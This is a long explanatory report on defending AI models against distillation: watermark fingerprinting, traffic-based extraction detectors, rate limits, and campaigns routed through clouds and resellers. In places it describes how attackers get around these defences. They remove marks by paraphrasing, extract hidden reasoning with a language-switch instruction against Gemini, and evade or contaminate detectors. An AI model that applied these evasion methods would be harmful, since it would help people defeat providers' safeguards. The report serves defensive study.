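Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapt antidistillation sampling to make the mark easier for a student to learn. The original method favours tokens that would harm a student, whereas theirs favours tokens that would make the student prefer the green list. Like the original, it uses a small stand-in for the unknown student. If the stand-in assigns probability p_P(v) to token v, and L is the total probability it assigns to green tokens, the method adds λ times the following score to the teacher's logit for v:

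Δ(v) = p_P(v) · (1 − L) if v is green

Δ(v) = −p_P(v) · L if v is not green

Suppose the stand-in assigns 60 per cent to "so", 30 to "then" and 10 to "snow", and that "so" and "snow" are green. L is 0.7, and the scores are 0.18 for "so", −0.21 for "then" and 0.03 for "snow". An ordinary green list would raise "so" and "snow" equally. The new method raises "so" six times as much as "snow", which strengthens the mark while pushing the teacher less towards an odd word.

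The researchers tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter teacher on school mathematics, dialogue and programming. At the same teacher accuracy in mathematics, the fingerprint gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary green list. They also trained 100 students on marked answers and 100 on unmarked ones. In the most realistic case, the tester had only API access, lacked the training text and had guessed the student's model family incorrectly. The fingerprint identified 55 per cent of the copies without a false alarm, while the green list identified 24 per cent.

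The method is an improvement, but it still missed almost half the copies. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, which is too high for a public accusation. The method also made the teacher much less accurate. The altered teacher solved only 67 per cent of the problems, while the same model solved about 90 per cent without alteration in Savani and colleagues' experiments.

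Xu and colleagues suggest applying the fingerprint only to traffic that the provider already suspects. The student's training data would then mix marked and unmarked answers. Their tests of such mixtures used a stronger setting, at which the teacher solved only 52 per cent of the problems. The evidence weakened as the share of marked answers fell. Selective marking also exposes wrongly suspected customers to the same risk as other secret changes to their answers.

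Their p-values are at least cautious. They use the formula

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

where n is the number of positions tested and g is the average probability, or observed share, of green tokens. For the earlier example of 2,700 green tokens in 10,000, this gives about 1 in 3,000 instead of 2 in a million. The formula gives an upper limit on the chance of a false alarm, so a provider that relies on it needs more evidence to reach the same threshold.

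### Removing the mark

A distiller can paraphrase the answers before training, which replaces many of the marked word choices. Pan and colleagues tested this with a standard paraphrasing model. For a green list based on one preceding token, the p-value on 30,000 tokens rose from about 10⁻⁷⁸ to 10⁻⁷, so the mark was weaker but still easy to detect. With a list based on two preceding tokens, the mark was undetectable even in a million tokens. *DistillGuard* found that paraphrasing causes little loss of quality.

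Pan and colleagues also removed the stronger marks without knowing the key or the type of watermark. They compared the student's predictions before and after training on the marked text, and treated a token as probably marked if it had become more likely after the same few preceding tokens in many different contexts. Their first method steered the paraphrasing model away from these tokens. Their second left the training data unchanged and made the tokens less likely when the trained student generated text. Both methods raised the p-value above 0.01 in every test, and the second left the student's benchmark scores about as high as before.

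The second method corrects the student's output but leaves the preference in its weights. If a company publishes the student model, the provider can download the weights, run them without the correction and look for the mark. Paraphrasing before training avoids this problem.

Further training on other text also weakens the mark. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student again, this time on human-written conversations, the p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. *On the Learnability of Watermarks* found that students lost the ability to produce marked text after fine-tuning on normal text. The two results are compatible if a faint preference remains in the weights after the output no longer looks marked. Neither experiment included the long reinforcement learning that a serious distiller would probably add.

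When a student learns from several teachers, their marks can also interfere with one another. Having several teachers may be normal, since US agencies accuse most of the Chinese companies of drawing on more than one American developer's models.

A distiller that uses the teacher as a grader can avoid the mark almost entirely, because a score such as 7 out of 10 contains too little text to carry a mark.

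### What a positive test proves

A positive test shows that a student learned from marked text, but not who collected the text or whether they broke any rules. Sander and colleagues note that people paid to write training examples sometimes use ChatGPT without telling the company that hired them. Marked answers also appear on public websites, so a developer that gathers text from the web will train on some of them. The experiments suggest that a small share of marked text in a fine-tuning set would often go undetected, but they don't show what happens when a model is pre-trained on trillions of tokens from a web full of marked text.

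A provider could reduce the risk of accidental exposure by using a separate key to mark text sent to suspected accounts. That text would seldom reach the web unless the distiller published it, sold it or passed it on to customers, as Moonshot did with Claude's answers. The provider could also compare how the student model responds to the campaign's stored exchanges and to similar marked text that was never sent to those accounts. A much stronger response to the campaign's text would be hard to explain by accidental exposure.

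A flawed test can also produce false accusations. In the API version of Sander and colleagues' test, the prompts contained marked text, and a student that repeated phrases from a prompt appeared to have inherited the mark. Before the researchers excluded these repetitions, students that had never seen marked training data had an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. Afterwards the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. A provider that tests many models also needs a strict threshold. If it checks 1,000 innocent models and accuses any with a p-value below 0.001, it should expect one false accusation.

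With these precautions, the test could produce evidence that a published model was trained on the provider's answers, and an independent examiner with the key could check it. Public accusations of distillation now lack such evidence. Account metadata can show who collected the answers, but only the provider holds it, and it doesn't show what happened to them afterwards. The provider would have to keep the key from the public, since anyone who had it could remove the mark or forge it in other text.

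*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* describes watermarks as useful for attribution and legal recourse but unable to prevent distillation. A positive watermark test could support a claim that a customer broke the terms of use. The provider would still have to connect the company that trained the student model to an account that accepted those terms, which may be impossible if the company bought transcripts from a reseller. A government considering sanctions might not need a contract, but it would also have to work out how the marked text reached the student.

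### Marks in use today

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all watermark some of their models' text, but none of them is publicly known to have used a watermark to prove distillation. They recently expanded watermarking in response to the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

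Google uses SynthID in Gemini and has open-sourced the text version, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic announced on 14 August that Claude would use a version of the same method. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives compliance with the Act as the reason and does not mention distillation. The announcement came too late for the Alibaba and Moonshot exchanges that Anthropic counted between May and July.

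Claude's watermark now covers text from the API and the major cloud services, which distillers use. But it has less effect on factual passages and on the code that distillers want, because the model often has only one correct choice in these cases. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also warns that several older models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, may not reliably mark their text at non-default sampling settings. A distiller can exploit this wherever the API still accepts those settings.

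OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, is even less suited to catching distillers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026) reports that OpenAI is introducing it for ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, but API customers get it only if they ask, so a distiller using the API can leave it off. The detector also performs much worse on mathematics. Replacing a quarter of the words in a 400-token passage with synonyms cut detection from about 92 per cent to 17 per cent.

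It is also unclear whether a student would inherit Claude's mark, because Anthropic has not disclosed how many preceding tokens the mark uses. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) looked for the mark from outside by having Claude models write a long number and then choose one of four fruits. In September, when Anthropic did not list Sonnet 5 as marked, the number's last digit had little effect on that model's choices. By November, Anthropic had listed it as marked, and the effect on the same prompts was about four times as large, in a pattern close to that of Claude Fable 5.1.

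The similarity suggests that the two models share a key. If they do, a mark found in a student would point to Claude but not to a particular Claude model. Desyatirikov could not determine the window's length. If it is three tokens or more, Pan and colleagues' results suggest that a student trained on a few hundred thousand answers would have no detectable mark.

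## Detecting extraction in one provider's traffic

A watermark test is possible only once the student model exists. Traffic detection is meant to find a campaign earlier, while the distiller is still collecting answers and a ban can limit what it gets. The provider searches its records of prompts, volumes and timing for signs that someone is using an account to train a student.

Extraction is hard to detect because a single extraction prompt usually looks like ordinary work. The sample that Anthropic published in February, which casts Claude as an expert data analyst, could have come from any consultancy. The provider can see the pattern only by comparing thousands of prompts, and by then the distiller has thousands of answers. A useful detector therefore has to flag distillers after few prompts without often flagging honest customers, who greatly outnumber distillers.

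### Signals in the prompts

Anthropic lists three signs of distillation: heavy volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that closely matches what is valuable for training a model.

One person's account usually covers a mixture of subjects, such as a software bug and a letter to a landlord. A distiller that wants a single skill asks about little else. According to SecureWorld, the September advisory describes volumes of thousands to millions of queries on one topic. But a company that sells tax software also sends only tax questions, so the subject matters too. Thousands of competition mathematics problems are more suspicious than thousands of invoices, because a student model can learn to reason from them.

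Extraction prompts are repetitive when software generates them by filling in a template. Honest developers use templates too, since most products built on an API put the same instructions before every customer's message. A template that appears in hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts is better evidence of extraction than repetition within one account. The accounts sharing it may still belong to people who installed the same popular coding tool.

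Asking a model for its reasoning is the closest a single prompt comes to signalling distillation, and Anthropic has built a detector for such requests. The Frontier Model Forum stresses that detection is hard because many ordinary users also want to see a model's reasoning. But few of them would ask a model to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, as DeepSeek did.

### Signals in the way accounts are used

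The signals in Help Net Security's summary of the advisory include continuous use, day and night, without normal human variation. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign averaged one exchange per account every 100 seconds. This signal is more useful for personal subscriptions than for API accounts, because companies often run large jobs overnight. It is also weaker when a distiller relays requests from its own customers, whose traffic rises and falls with their working day. The provider might then notice, for example, that an account registered in Ohio is busiest during office hours in Beijing.

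New customers tend to start with a few tests and increase their usage gradually. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look for new accounts that reach maximum usage immediately, and to compare each account's usage with its subscription. A subscription has a fixed price, so a distiller gets the most for its money by using the whole allowance. The agencies report that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. According to SecureWorld, StepFun pooled employees' accounts and balanced sessions between them. An individual subscription with as much traffic as a large company is therefore suspicious, though it may belong to an enthusiast who leaves several coding agents running.

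DeepSeek's accounts showed synchronised timing, which can expose a group of accounts even when each one looks normal. The advisory's indicators also include sudden changes in identifying metadata, which might occur when a distiller moves a pool of accounts to new infrastructure. Unrelated customers sometimes act in sync too, as when thousands of programs reconnect within the same minute after an outage.

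Combining signals helps, but less than it would if the signals were unrelated. If three unrelated signals each appeared in one honest account in 100, only one honest account in a million would show all three. But the signals often appear together. For example, a company that classifies documents all night with one template shows narrow topics, repetition and continuous use. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) cautions that high volume alone does not establish malicious activity, and that providers also need to compare identities, infrastructure and access routes.

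### A campaign against Gemini

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The distiller tried to get the full reasoning, which Google withholds, by instructing Gemini to think in the main language of the user's input. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks, and Google concluded that the distiller probably wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

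Google reports that its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the internal reasoning, but it doesn't explain how they recognised it. A search for narrow topics would probably have missed the campaign, but the repeated instruction would have stood out. That instruction also has a legitimate use, since a French-speaking developer might want the reasoning in French.

It is unclear from "real time" how much the distiller obtained. The campaign was two-thirds the size of the DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February, so Google either recognised it late or let the prompts continue with protections in place. Google does have defences that can make answers less useful to a student model as they are generated. It has not said who was responsible, and attributes extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world.

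### From images to text

Judging a customer's whole stream of queries began with image classifiers. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) covers attackers who had few real images and made more by altering them. One well-known attack moved each value in an image up or down by the same fixed amount, so every synthetic image was about the same distance from its original. PRADA measures the distances between a customer's queries and raises an alarm when they depart from a normal distribution (a bell curve). It detected every extraction attack then known, with no false positives.

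An attacker with enough real images doesn't need to make synthetic ones. *D-ADD* (2025) found that PRADA was insensitive to KnockoffNets, an attack that might, for instance, send ordinary pictures of clothing to a classifier trained on handwritten digits. Distillers of language models don't need synthetic queries either, because they have an almost unlimited supply of natural text.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested PRADA on text and found that, in its original form, it could not tell attackers from honest users. It raised alarms on 51.6 per cent of honest users' streams and 49.0 per cent of attackers'. SEAT, a 2021 detector, looks for accounts with many pairs of similar queries. On images, it had forced attackers to use 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts, but on text it did no better than PRADA, flagging 14.3 per cent of honest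 accounts and 15.0 per cent of attackers'.

### Comparing a window with normal traffic

Liu and colleagues' own detector measures how far a batch of incoming prompts, called a traffic window, differs as a whole from the provider's normal traffic. It doesn't classify individual prompts as malicious or benign. A window can contain prompts from one account, several accounts or the entire service. Most of their tests used windows of 1,500 prompts.

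A small language model first converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places prompts with similar meanings close together. "How do I reverse a list in Python?" and "Flip the order of a Python array" would get similar embeddings although they share few words. The detector then compares two embeddings x and y with a function called a kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the embeddings. The result is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart, and σ determines how quickly it falls. Liu and colleagues base σ on the typical distance between normal prompts. They average the results for four values of σ, from half to four times that base, so that the detector doesn't rely on a single choice.

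The comparison between batches is called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For a batch of m normal prompts with embeddings x₁ to xₘ and a window of n incoming prompts with embeddings y₁ to yₙ, its square is estimated as

MMD² = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The sums within a batch leave out pairs in which i equals j, because they compare a prompt with itself. The formula adds the average similarity within the normal batch to the average similarity within the window, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two.

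Suppose that two normal prompts have an average similarity of 0.40, whether they come from the same batch or different ones. For two normal batches, the result is 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.40, or zero. A distiller's prompts might have an average similarity of 0.50 to one another and only 0.38 to normal prompts. The result is then 0.40 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.38, or 0.14. (These figures are invented.)

Honest prompts in the same window dilute the signal quickly. If attack prompts make up a fraction ρ of the window, the expected value of MMD² is ρ² times its value for pure attack traffic. In the example, it falls from 0.14 to 0.0014 when attack prompts make up 10 per cent of the window, and to 0.00035 at 5 per cent. Random variation in MMD² between normal windows is roughly inversely proportional to window size, so if a distiller halves its share of the traffic, the provider needs a window about four times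 as large to detect it equally well.

Liu and colleagues compare 1,000 pairs of normal batches and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results. The provider therefore needs no examples of attacks, which helps because distillers keep changing their prompts. For each incoming window, the detector averages MMD² over 20 different normal batches and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

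A threshold at the 95th percentile should produce false alarms about 5 per cent of the time, and the measured rate was 5.3 per cent with one normal batch per window. Averaging over 20 batches removes much of the random variation, so normal windows cross the threshold far less often.

### Results

Liu and colleagues paired attack prompts from four published extraction methods with various kinds of normal text, in 14 combinations. The attack prompts included generated medical questions, reading-comprehension questions inside a template, and text based on Wikipedia. The normal text included medical questions from real conversations with ChatGPT, film reviews and news articles. Liu and colleagues also adapted six other methods to the same task. The table gives the share of normal windows each method wrongly flagged, then the share of windows it detected when attack prompts made up 5 to 100 per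 cent of the window.

| Detector | What it measures | False positives | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | difference between whole batches | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | distance of prompts from the centre of normal traffic | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| DATE | how unusual a trained model finds the wording | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
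| SEAT | share of very similar pairs | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Pseudo-energy | distance from clusters of normal prompts | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| CAP | how widely the prompts spread over possible meanings | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 86.0% | 95.4% |
| PRADA | distances between neighbouring prompts | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

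Only the Mahalanobis method detected more attacks than MMD at 5 per cent, and it wrongly flagged one normal window in seven. A provider can instead make MMD more sensitive by lowering its threshold. In a separate test on five of the combinations, lowering the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised detection at 5 per cent from 74.4 to 83.6 per cent and false positives from zero to 1.6 per cent. The choice of embedding model mattered somewhat more for heavily diluted attacks. Across five models, detection at 5 per cent ranged from 52 to 72 per cent, with false positives between 0.3 and 1.7 per cent.

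The false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent is probably too optimistic for individual accounts. Liu and colleagues drew their normal test windows at random from the same collection as the reference batches, but a real customer's prompts are not a random sample of a provider's traffic. A law firm's 1,500 prompts may all concern contracts, and the detector could easily flag every one of its windows. The test measured how often chance alone triggers an alarm, and did not include honest customers whose work is unusual. Mixing prompts from many accounts in each window reduces this problem but also dilutes the attacker's prompts.

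The test also included no long conversations or tool calls, although in the campaigns that worry providers most, the Chinese companies mainly sought agentic coding. Attacks were hardest to detect when their text resembled the normal traffic, and a coding campaign hidden among ordinary programmers may be harder still to detect.

### How long a window takes to fill

Liu and colleagues still detected almost all attack traffic with smaller windows of 100 prompts when an account sent nothing else. But when only 10 per cent of the prompts in a window were attacks, the detection rate was 4.8 per cent with windows of 100, compared with 93.6 per cent with windows of 1,500.

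At Alibaba's peak rate, an account would fill a 1,500-prompt window in about 42 hours. The accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure averaged fewer than 700 exchanges in total, which is less than half of that window but enough to fill several small windows. Moonshot's ten-day episode would be much harder to detect because each account sent fewer than six requests a day. At that rate, an account would take 18 days to send 100 prompts and about nine months to send 1,500, so the provider would have to combine prompts from several accounts in one window.

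### Evasion and contaminated records

A distiller that knows about the detector can choose prompts that look more normal. Liu and colleagues tested this with two changes to an attack on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. When attack prompts made up 5 per cent of a window, penalising prompts that would raise the MMD score reduced detection from 84 to 70 per cent, and favouring prompts close to normal traffic reduced it to 78 per cent. When attack prompts made up 10 per cent or more, detection stayed at 100 per cent.

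Either change also gave the attacker a worse copy, cutting the student's accuracy from 76 per cent to 67 per cent. Guessing would be right about half the time on such a task, so the student lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing. The trade-off is encouraging for providers, but Liu and colleagues tested it on a single task and acknowledge that stronger attackers could paraphrase their prompts or choose from a larger pool.

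A distiller that uses real users' prompts, as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi did, may not face this trade-off. Its traffic resembles ordinary use, and the answers are valuable because they cover the work its customers pay for. A detector that depends on unusual content would probably do worse against such a campaign than it did in these experiments.

The provider also has to know what normal traffic looks like, but its past records may contain distillation it never noticed. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of such contamination by mixing attack prompts into the reference collection.

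| Attack prompts in the reference collection | Normal windows flagged | Detected at 5% | Detected at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The results in the last two rows seem odd, but they arise because the detector measures distance from the reference collection. If 10 per cent of that collection is attack traffic, a window with the same proportion looks normal, while a clean window looks strange. A distiller could exploit this by increasing its traffic slowly enough for it to enter the reference collection.

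A provider can protect itself by building the collection from customers it has good reason to trust and checking every update. It can't freeze the collection, because honest use changes too. The release of a popular coding agent could shift a provider's traffic within weeks, and an outdated detector would flag the new users as distillers. Liu and colleagues recommend regularly recalibrating the detector with recent traffic, which brings back some risk of contamination.

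### Few distillers among many customers

Even a detector with very few false positives can produce mostly false alarms when distillation is rare. Suppose a provider checks a million windows a day, or 1.5 billion prompts, and one window in 10,000 contains 10 per cent attack traffic:

Windows with attack traffic: 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100

True alarms: 100 × 93.7% ≈ 94

False alarms: 999,900 × 0.3% ≈ 3,000

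Only about 3 per cent of the alarms would be correct. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would lock out roughly 32 innocent customers for each distiller, assuming one customer per window. The Mahalanobis method would be far worse, with about 142,000 false alarms for 83 true ones.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common distillation is. If one window in 100 contained attack traffic, there would be about 9,370 true alarms and 2,970 false ones, so about three-quarters would be correct. A provider could therefore act faster on traffic from a source it already suspects, such as a particular proxy network, than on its traffic as a whole.

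Reviewing the original 3,094 alarms by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 65 people an eight-hour day. A second automatic check, based on different evidence such as payment details or timing, could reduce the number that need review. If it dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms and kept 90 per cent of the true ones, the reviewers would have about 30 innocent windows and 84 malicious ones left.

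Waiting for a second alarm from the same account is less effective than it seems, because a customer whose unusual work triggers the detector one day will trigger it again the next. The chance of two false alarms in a row would be only nine in a million if they occurred independently.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle than reviewers' time. In one timing test, the full procedure took 396 seconds for 300 windows, so about 15 computers like the one used could check a million windows a day. Longer prompts from coding agents would require more computers.

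### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how much an account can use in a given period. A provider can apply it without judging the customer's intentions, and the US agencies recommend it alongside monitoring and other controls. Used alone, it mainly leads distillers to use more accounts, and Help Net Security reports that the companies already pool premium accounts to avoid usage limits.

If Anthropic had capped each of Alibaba's 3,500 accounts at 100 exchanges a day, together they could still have produced 350,000 a day. At that rate, Alibaba could have collected 800,000 exchanges, one for each example in R1's fine-tuning set, in a little over two days, compared with about six hours at the campaign's peak. Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts to keep up its original pace. The cap would not have affected Moonshot's accounts, which made fewer than six requests a day.

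Rate limits are much more effective against live grading. At 350,000 exchanges a day, a distiller would need about four years to grade the 524 million attempts in Epoch AI's reconstruction of R1's main training run, or about two years if the run actually had half as many attempts. A limit could therefore push distillers towards collecting answers they can store, even if it doesn't stop them from copying the model.

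A cap of 100 exchanges a day would also restrict honest programmers, because a coding agent can send more than that in an afternoon. A gentler option is to start new accounts with a low limit and raise it as they build up a record, which prevents new accounts from running at full volume from the start. A distiller can respond by preparing accounts weeks ahead or using a stolen API key from an established company, but both take effort, and having to prepare accounts makes banned ones slower to replace.

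### The privacy cost

The provider has to keep some record of prompts to find patterns across thousands of them. People send models their contracts, medical questions and unpublished code, and most of these people have nothing to do with distillation. Liu and colleagues warn of the privacy risks and recommend that providers collect as little data as possible, restrict who can see it and limit how long they keep it.

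The detector reads only prompts, not the model's answers. A provider could also delete the text of the prompts and keep just their embeddings, which would at least stop employees from casually reading private messages. But the detector works only because an embedding still records roughly what a prompt was about. Someone with access to the records could, for example, find every customer who had asked about bankruptcy.

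Short retention periods protect customers but make slow campaigns harder to detect. If the provider deletes its records after 30 days, it never has more than 180 prompts to examine from an account that sends six a day. Signals such as timing and volume are less intrusive because the provider can measure them without recording what anyone wrote. It could use them to screen all accounts and examine prompts only from those that look suspicious, but a campaign that imitated normal timing would then escape closer inspection.

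### Honest customers who resemble distillers

Data-labelling firms are among the hardest customers to tell apart from distillers. They may send a model hundreds of thousands of items with the same instructions and have it classify or grade each one, often around the clock. Their clients may well use the results to train an AI model, perhaps a small one that sorts customer complaints. Whether this breaks the terms of use depends on how the client uses the labels, which the provider can't see in the traffic and the firm may not know.

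Evaluators' tests can also look a lot like distillation, and evaluators tend to switch to a new model as soon as it comes out, much as MiniMax did. SecureWorld rightly notes that behavioural rules can miss distillers and can also mistake benchmarking projects and large business customers for them.

Query volume separates some of these cases. An evaluator who asks 500 questions 16 times each makes 8,000 exchanges, far fewer than a general reasoning model needs for training. But the Shanghai researchers changed a student model's behaviour with about 5,000 answers from o1. A threshold high enough to spare most evaluators would therefore also miss small, specialised distillation.

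Evaluators could identify themselves to the provider in advance, and many would probably do so to avoid a ban. But some have good reason not to, such as independent testers who use ordinary accounts to make sure they get the same model and safeguards as other customers.

Liu and colleagues recommend human review before a provider acts against an account, and a clear way to appeal. When an alarm is uncertain, a temporary rate limit, explained to the customer, would be a reasonable first response. It slows a distiller while someone checks, and an honest customer who needs the full volume can say so. The provider should also record how many appeals succeed, because successful appeals would reveal at least some of the false positives that laboratory tests leave out.

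## Campaigns split across clouds, aggregators and resellers

A provider can search only the traffic that reaches its own servers, and large distillers usually spread their requests over several providers. In an example from CNAS, a distiller reaches GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's API, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services (AWS) at the same time. If it divides its prompts equally, each company sees a third of them, and none knows how large the campaign is. According to Help Net Security, the Chinese companies run central systems that route each request according to availability and remaining quotas. They also strip identifying information from the requests.

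Splitting a campaign across providers can weaken detection more than proportionally. In the batch detector that Liu and colleagues tested, the signal depends on the square of the attacker's share of the traffic. Suppose a distiller's prompts make up 10 per cent of one provider's window, and the distiller then spreads them evenly over five providers of the same size. Its share at each falls to 2 per cent and the signal to a twenty-fifth, so each provider would need a window about 25 times as large to detect the campaign equally well. The split makes no difference to a window that contains only one busy account, because no other traffic dilutes that account's prompts.

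### Who sees which signals

CNAS sorts the evidence of distillation into four kinds:

- Prompt signals are what the customer asks for and what the model returns.
- Identity signals include the account's age, email address, billing details and API key.
- Network signals include the internet address a request comes from and whether its location fits the account.
- Behavioural signals include volume, templates that recur across accounts and sudden moves to a new model.

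The table applies these to the companies and tools that can stand between a distiller and a model. CNAS calls aggregators "commercial token mixers" and uses the agencies' term "transfer stations" for resellers.

| | What it can see | What it hides from the company running the model | What it could share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | all four kinds on its own API, often little on a cloud platform | – | account and network details, behaviour, hashed prompts |
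| Cloud company | all four kinds on its own platform | – | the same, within its privacy promises |
| Aggregator | its customers' accounts, network origin and requests | identity and network; it also divides behaviour among providers | which customer sent which request |
| Self-hosted router | everything, but only the distiller has access to it | nothing by itself, but it divides behaviour among providers | nothing |
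| Reseller | anything from very little to full requests, depending on its role | identity, network and much of the behaviour | customer records, which it has good reason to withhold |

Developers have the strongest incentive to act because their business depends on having better models than their competitors. CNAS reckons that they lose more by helping a competitor than they earn from a distiller's API fees. But stricter controls put off honest customers, and Toner (2026) told the Senate that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

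A developer may see almost none of the traffic to its models on a cloud platform. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to AWS rather than to Anthropic. AWS promises, as quoted by CNAS, that "users' inputs and model outputs are not shared with any model providers". A bank or hospital may choose a cloud service for this reason, but the same promise can prevent Anthropic from noticing that a template it has just banned on its own API is now arriving through Bedrock.

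AWS could look for the template itself, but its privacy commitments may also limit what its staff can do with customers' prompts. CNAS adds that the relevant information is often scattered among security, trust and safety, and sales teams, and that contracts between clouds and developers can leave it unclear who is responsible for stopping a campaign. Cloud companies also have less to lose than developers do, because they earn money from whichever models their customers prefer. The large cloud companies offer open models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot alongside American ones.

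A developer could partly solve this problem by giving its detection software to the cloud company. The cloud company would run the software on its own servers and act on the alarms, without sending any prompts to the developer. CNAS similarly suggests that smaller companies could build the large developers' tools into their own products. This approach would be harder to use with customers whose contracts forbid the provider to store prompts, since a detector needs a record of many prompts to find a pattern. Anthropic reports that researchers linked to hostile states have already abused such zero-retention arrangements to evade its controls.

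Aggregators such as OpenRouter and Eden AI give software developers one connection to many models. Their customers can switch to a cheaper model, or to another provider during an outage, without rewriting their software. But the aggregator may send requests under its own credentials and from its own servers, so a Chinese distiller's request looks to OpenAI or Google like any other from that aggregator. The aggregator can also divide one customer's requests among several providers. It has the records that would link those requests to the customer, but it has no duty to hand them over and earns more as its traffic grows.

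OpenRouter lets customers restrict their requests to models whose owners permit distillation. This helps companies that want to obey the terms of use, but a distiller who is willing to break them can leave the setting off.

A company can also run routing software on its own computers, such as LiteLLM, an open-source program that does much the same job as an aggregator. Many companies have ordinary reasons to use it. When a distiller uses it, no outside firm holds records that an investigator could request. CNAS points out that governments can't usefully regulate such software, because anyone can set up another copy from the public code. But the program doesn't hide the user's identity, so a distiller still needs false accounts or a reseller to do that.

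### OpenAI's memo to Congress

OpenAI described some of these routes in a memo of 12 February 2026 to the House of Representatives' select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. According to the Reuters text in The News, OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reaching its models through "obfuscated third-party routers and other ways that mask their source". It said the employees had also written code to collect answers automatically. OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers (Taipei Times, 2026).

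Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* also quotes OpenAI's memo as saying that Chinese companies had moved beyond extracting reasoning traces and now combined synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning in one process. A distiller can send each of these jobs to a different provider, so a company that sees only the cleaning work may not recognise it as part of a distillation campaign.

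OpenAI has a commercial interest in measures against DeepSeek, but its account agrees with what Anthropic found separately on its own service. It also shows that routers don't always hide the source, since OpenAI was able to link the user accounts to DeepSeek's staff.

OpenAI has since disrupted another attempt to extract hidden reasoning and linked some of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot has told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation.

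### The reseller market

Most customers of Chinese resellers are probably not distillers. American companies don't sell their best models in China, so programmers, students and researchers buy access from intermediaries to write code or translate documents. Their fees pay for the servers and accounts that distillers also use. By July 2026 Anthropic had blocked almost 700,000 accounts that used Claude in China, according to RTVI's *Китай тайно использует американский ИИ для обучения своих нейросетей*, a Russian summary of Washington Post reporting. That is nearly thirty times the number of accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure about distillation.

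The trade is fairly open. CNAS found that the leading seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had completed more than 50,000 transactions. The Information reported that six of about 30 tenants in an ordinary Beijing office building sell access to American models (cited in 안, 2026, *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*).

Resellers charge far less than the companies whose models they sell. The Korean column puts the headline price at 10 per cent of the official price, and The Washington Post's reporters found $100 subscriptions on sale for $12. A reseller that paid full price would lose money on every sale, so it has to get access for less or make money from its customers in another way. Anthropic reports that resellers use stolen payment cards and API keys, and that they often save their customers' conversations, which they can sell.

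Resellers treat bans as a running cost. One large operator, which claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, includes a "ban cost" in its expenses. Resellers use open-source software to bill customers and spread requests across accounts, and they rent servers, many in Hong Kong and Singapore, to hide where the requests come from. CNAS argues that providers can't simply block these servers, because honest companies use the same hosting services and resellers replace blocked addresses faster than providers can list them.

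Mixing customers also makes each account hard to judge. Anthropic investigated one account that appeared to belong to a single person but was relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. A detector that compared this account's prompts with normal traffic would have found a wide range of subjects, as it would for a busy office sharing one account.

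A reseller can't hide prompts from the company that runs the model, because the model has to process them to answer. That company may therefore recognise a prompt template that appears in many resold accounts, even if it can't tell who sent it.

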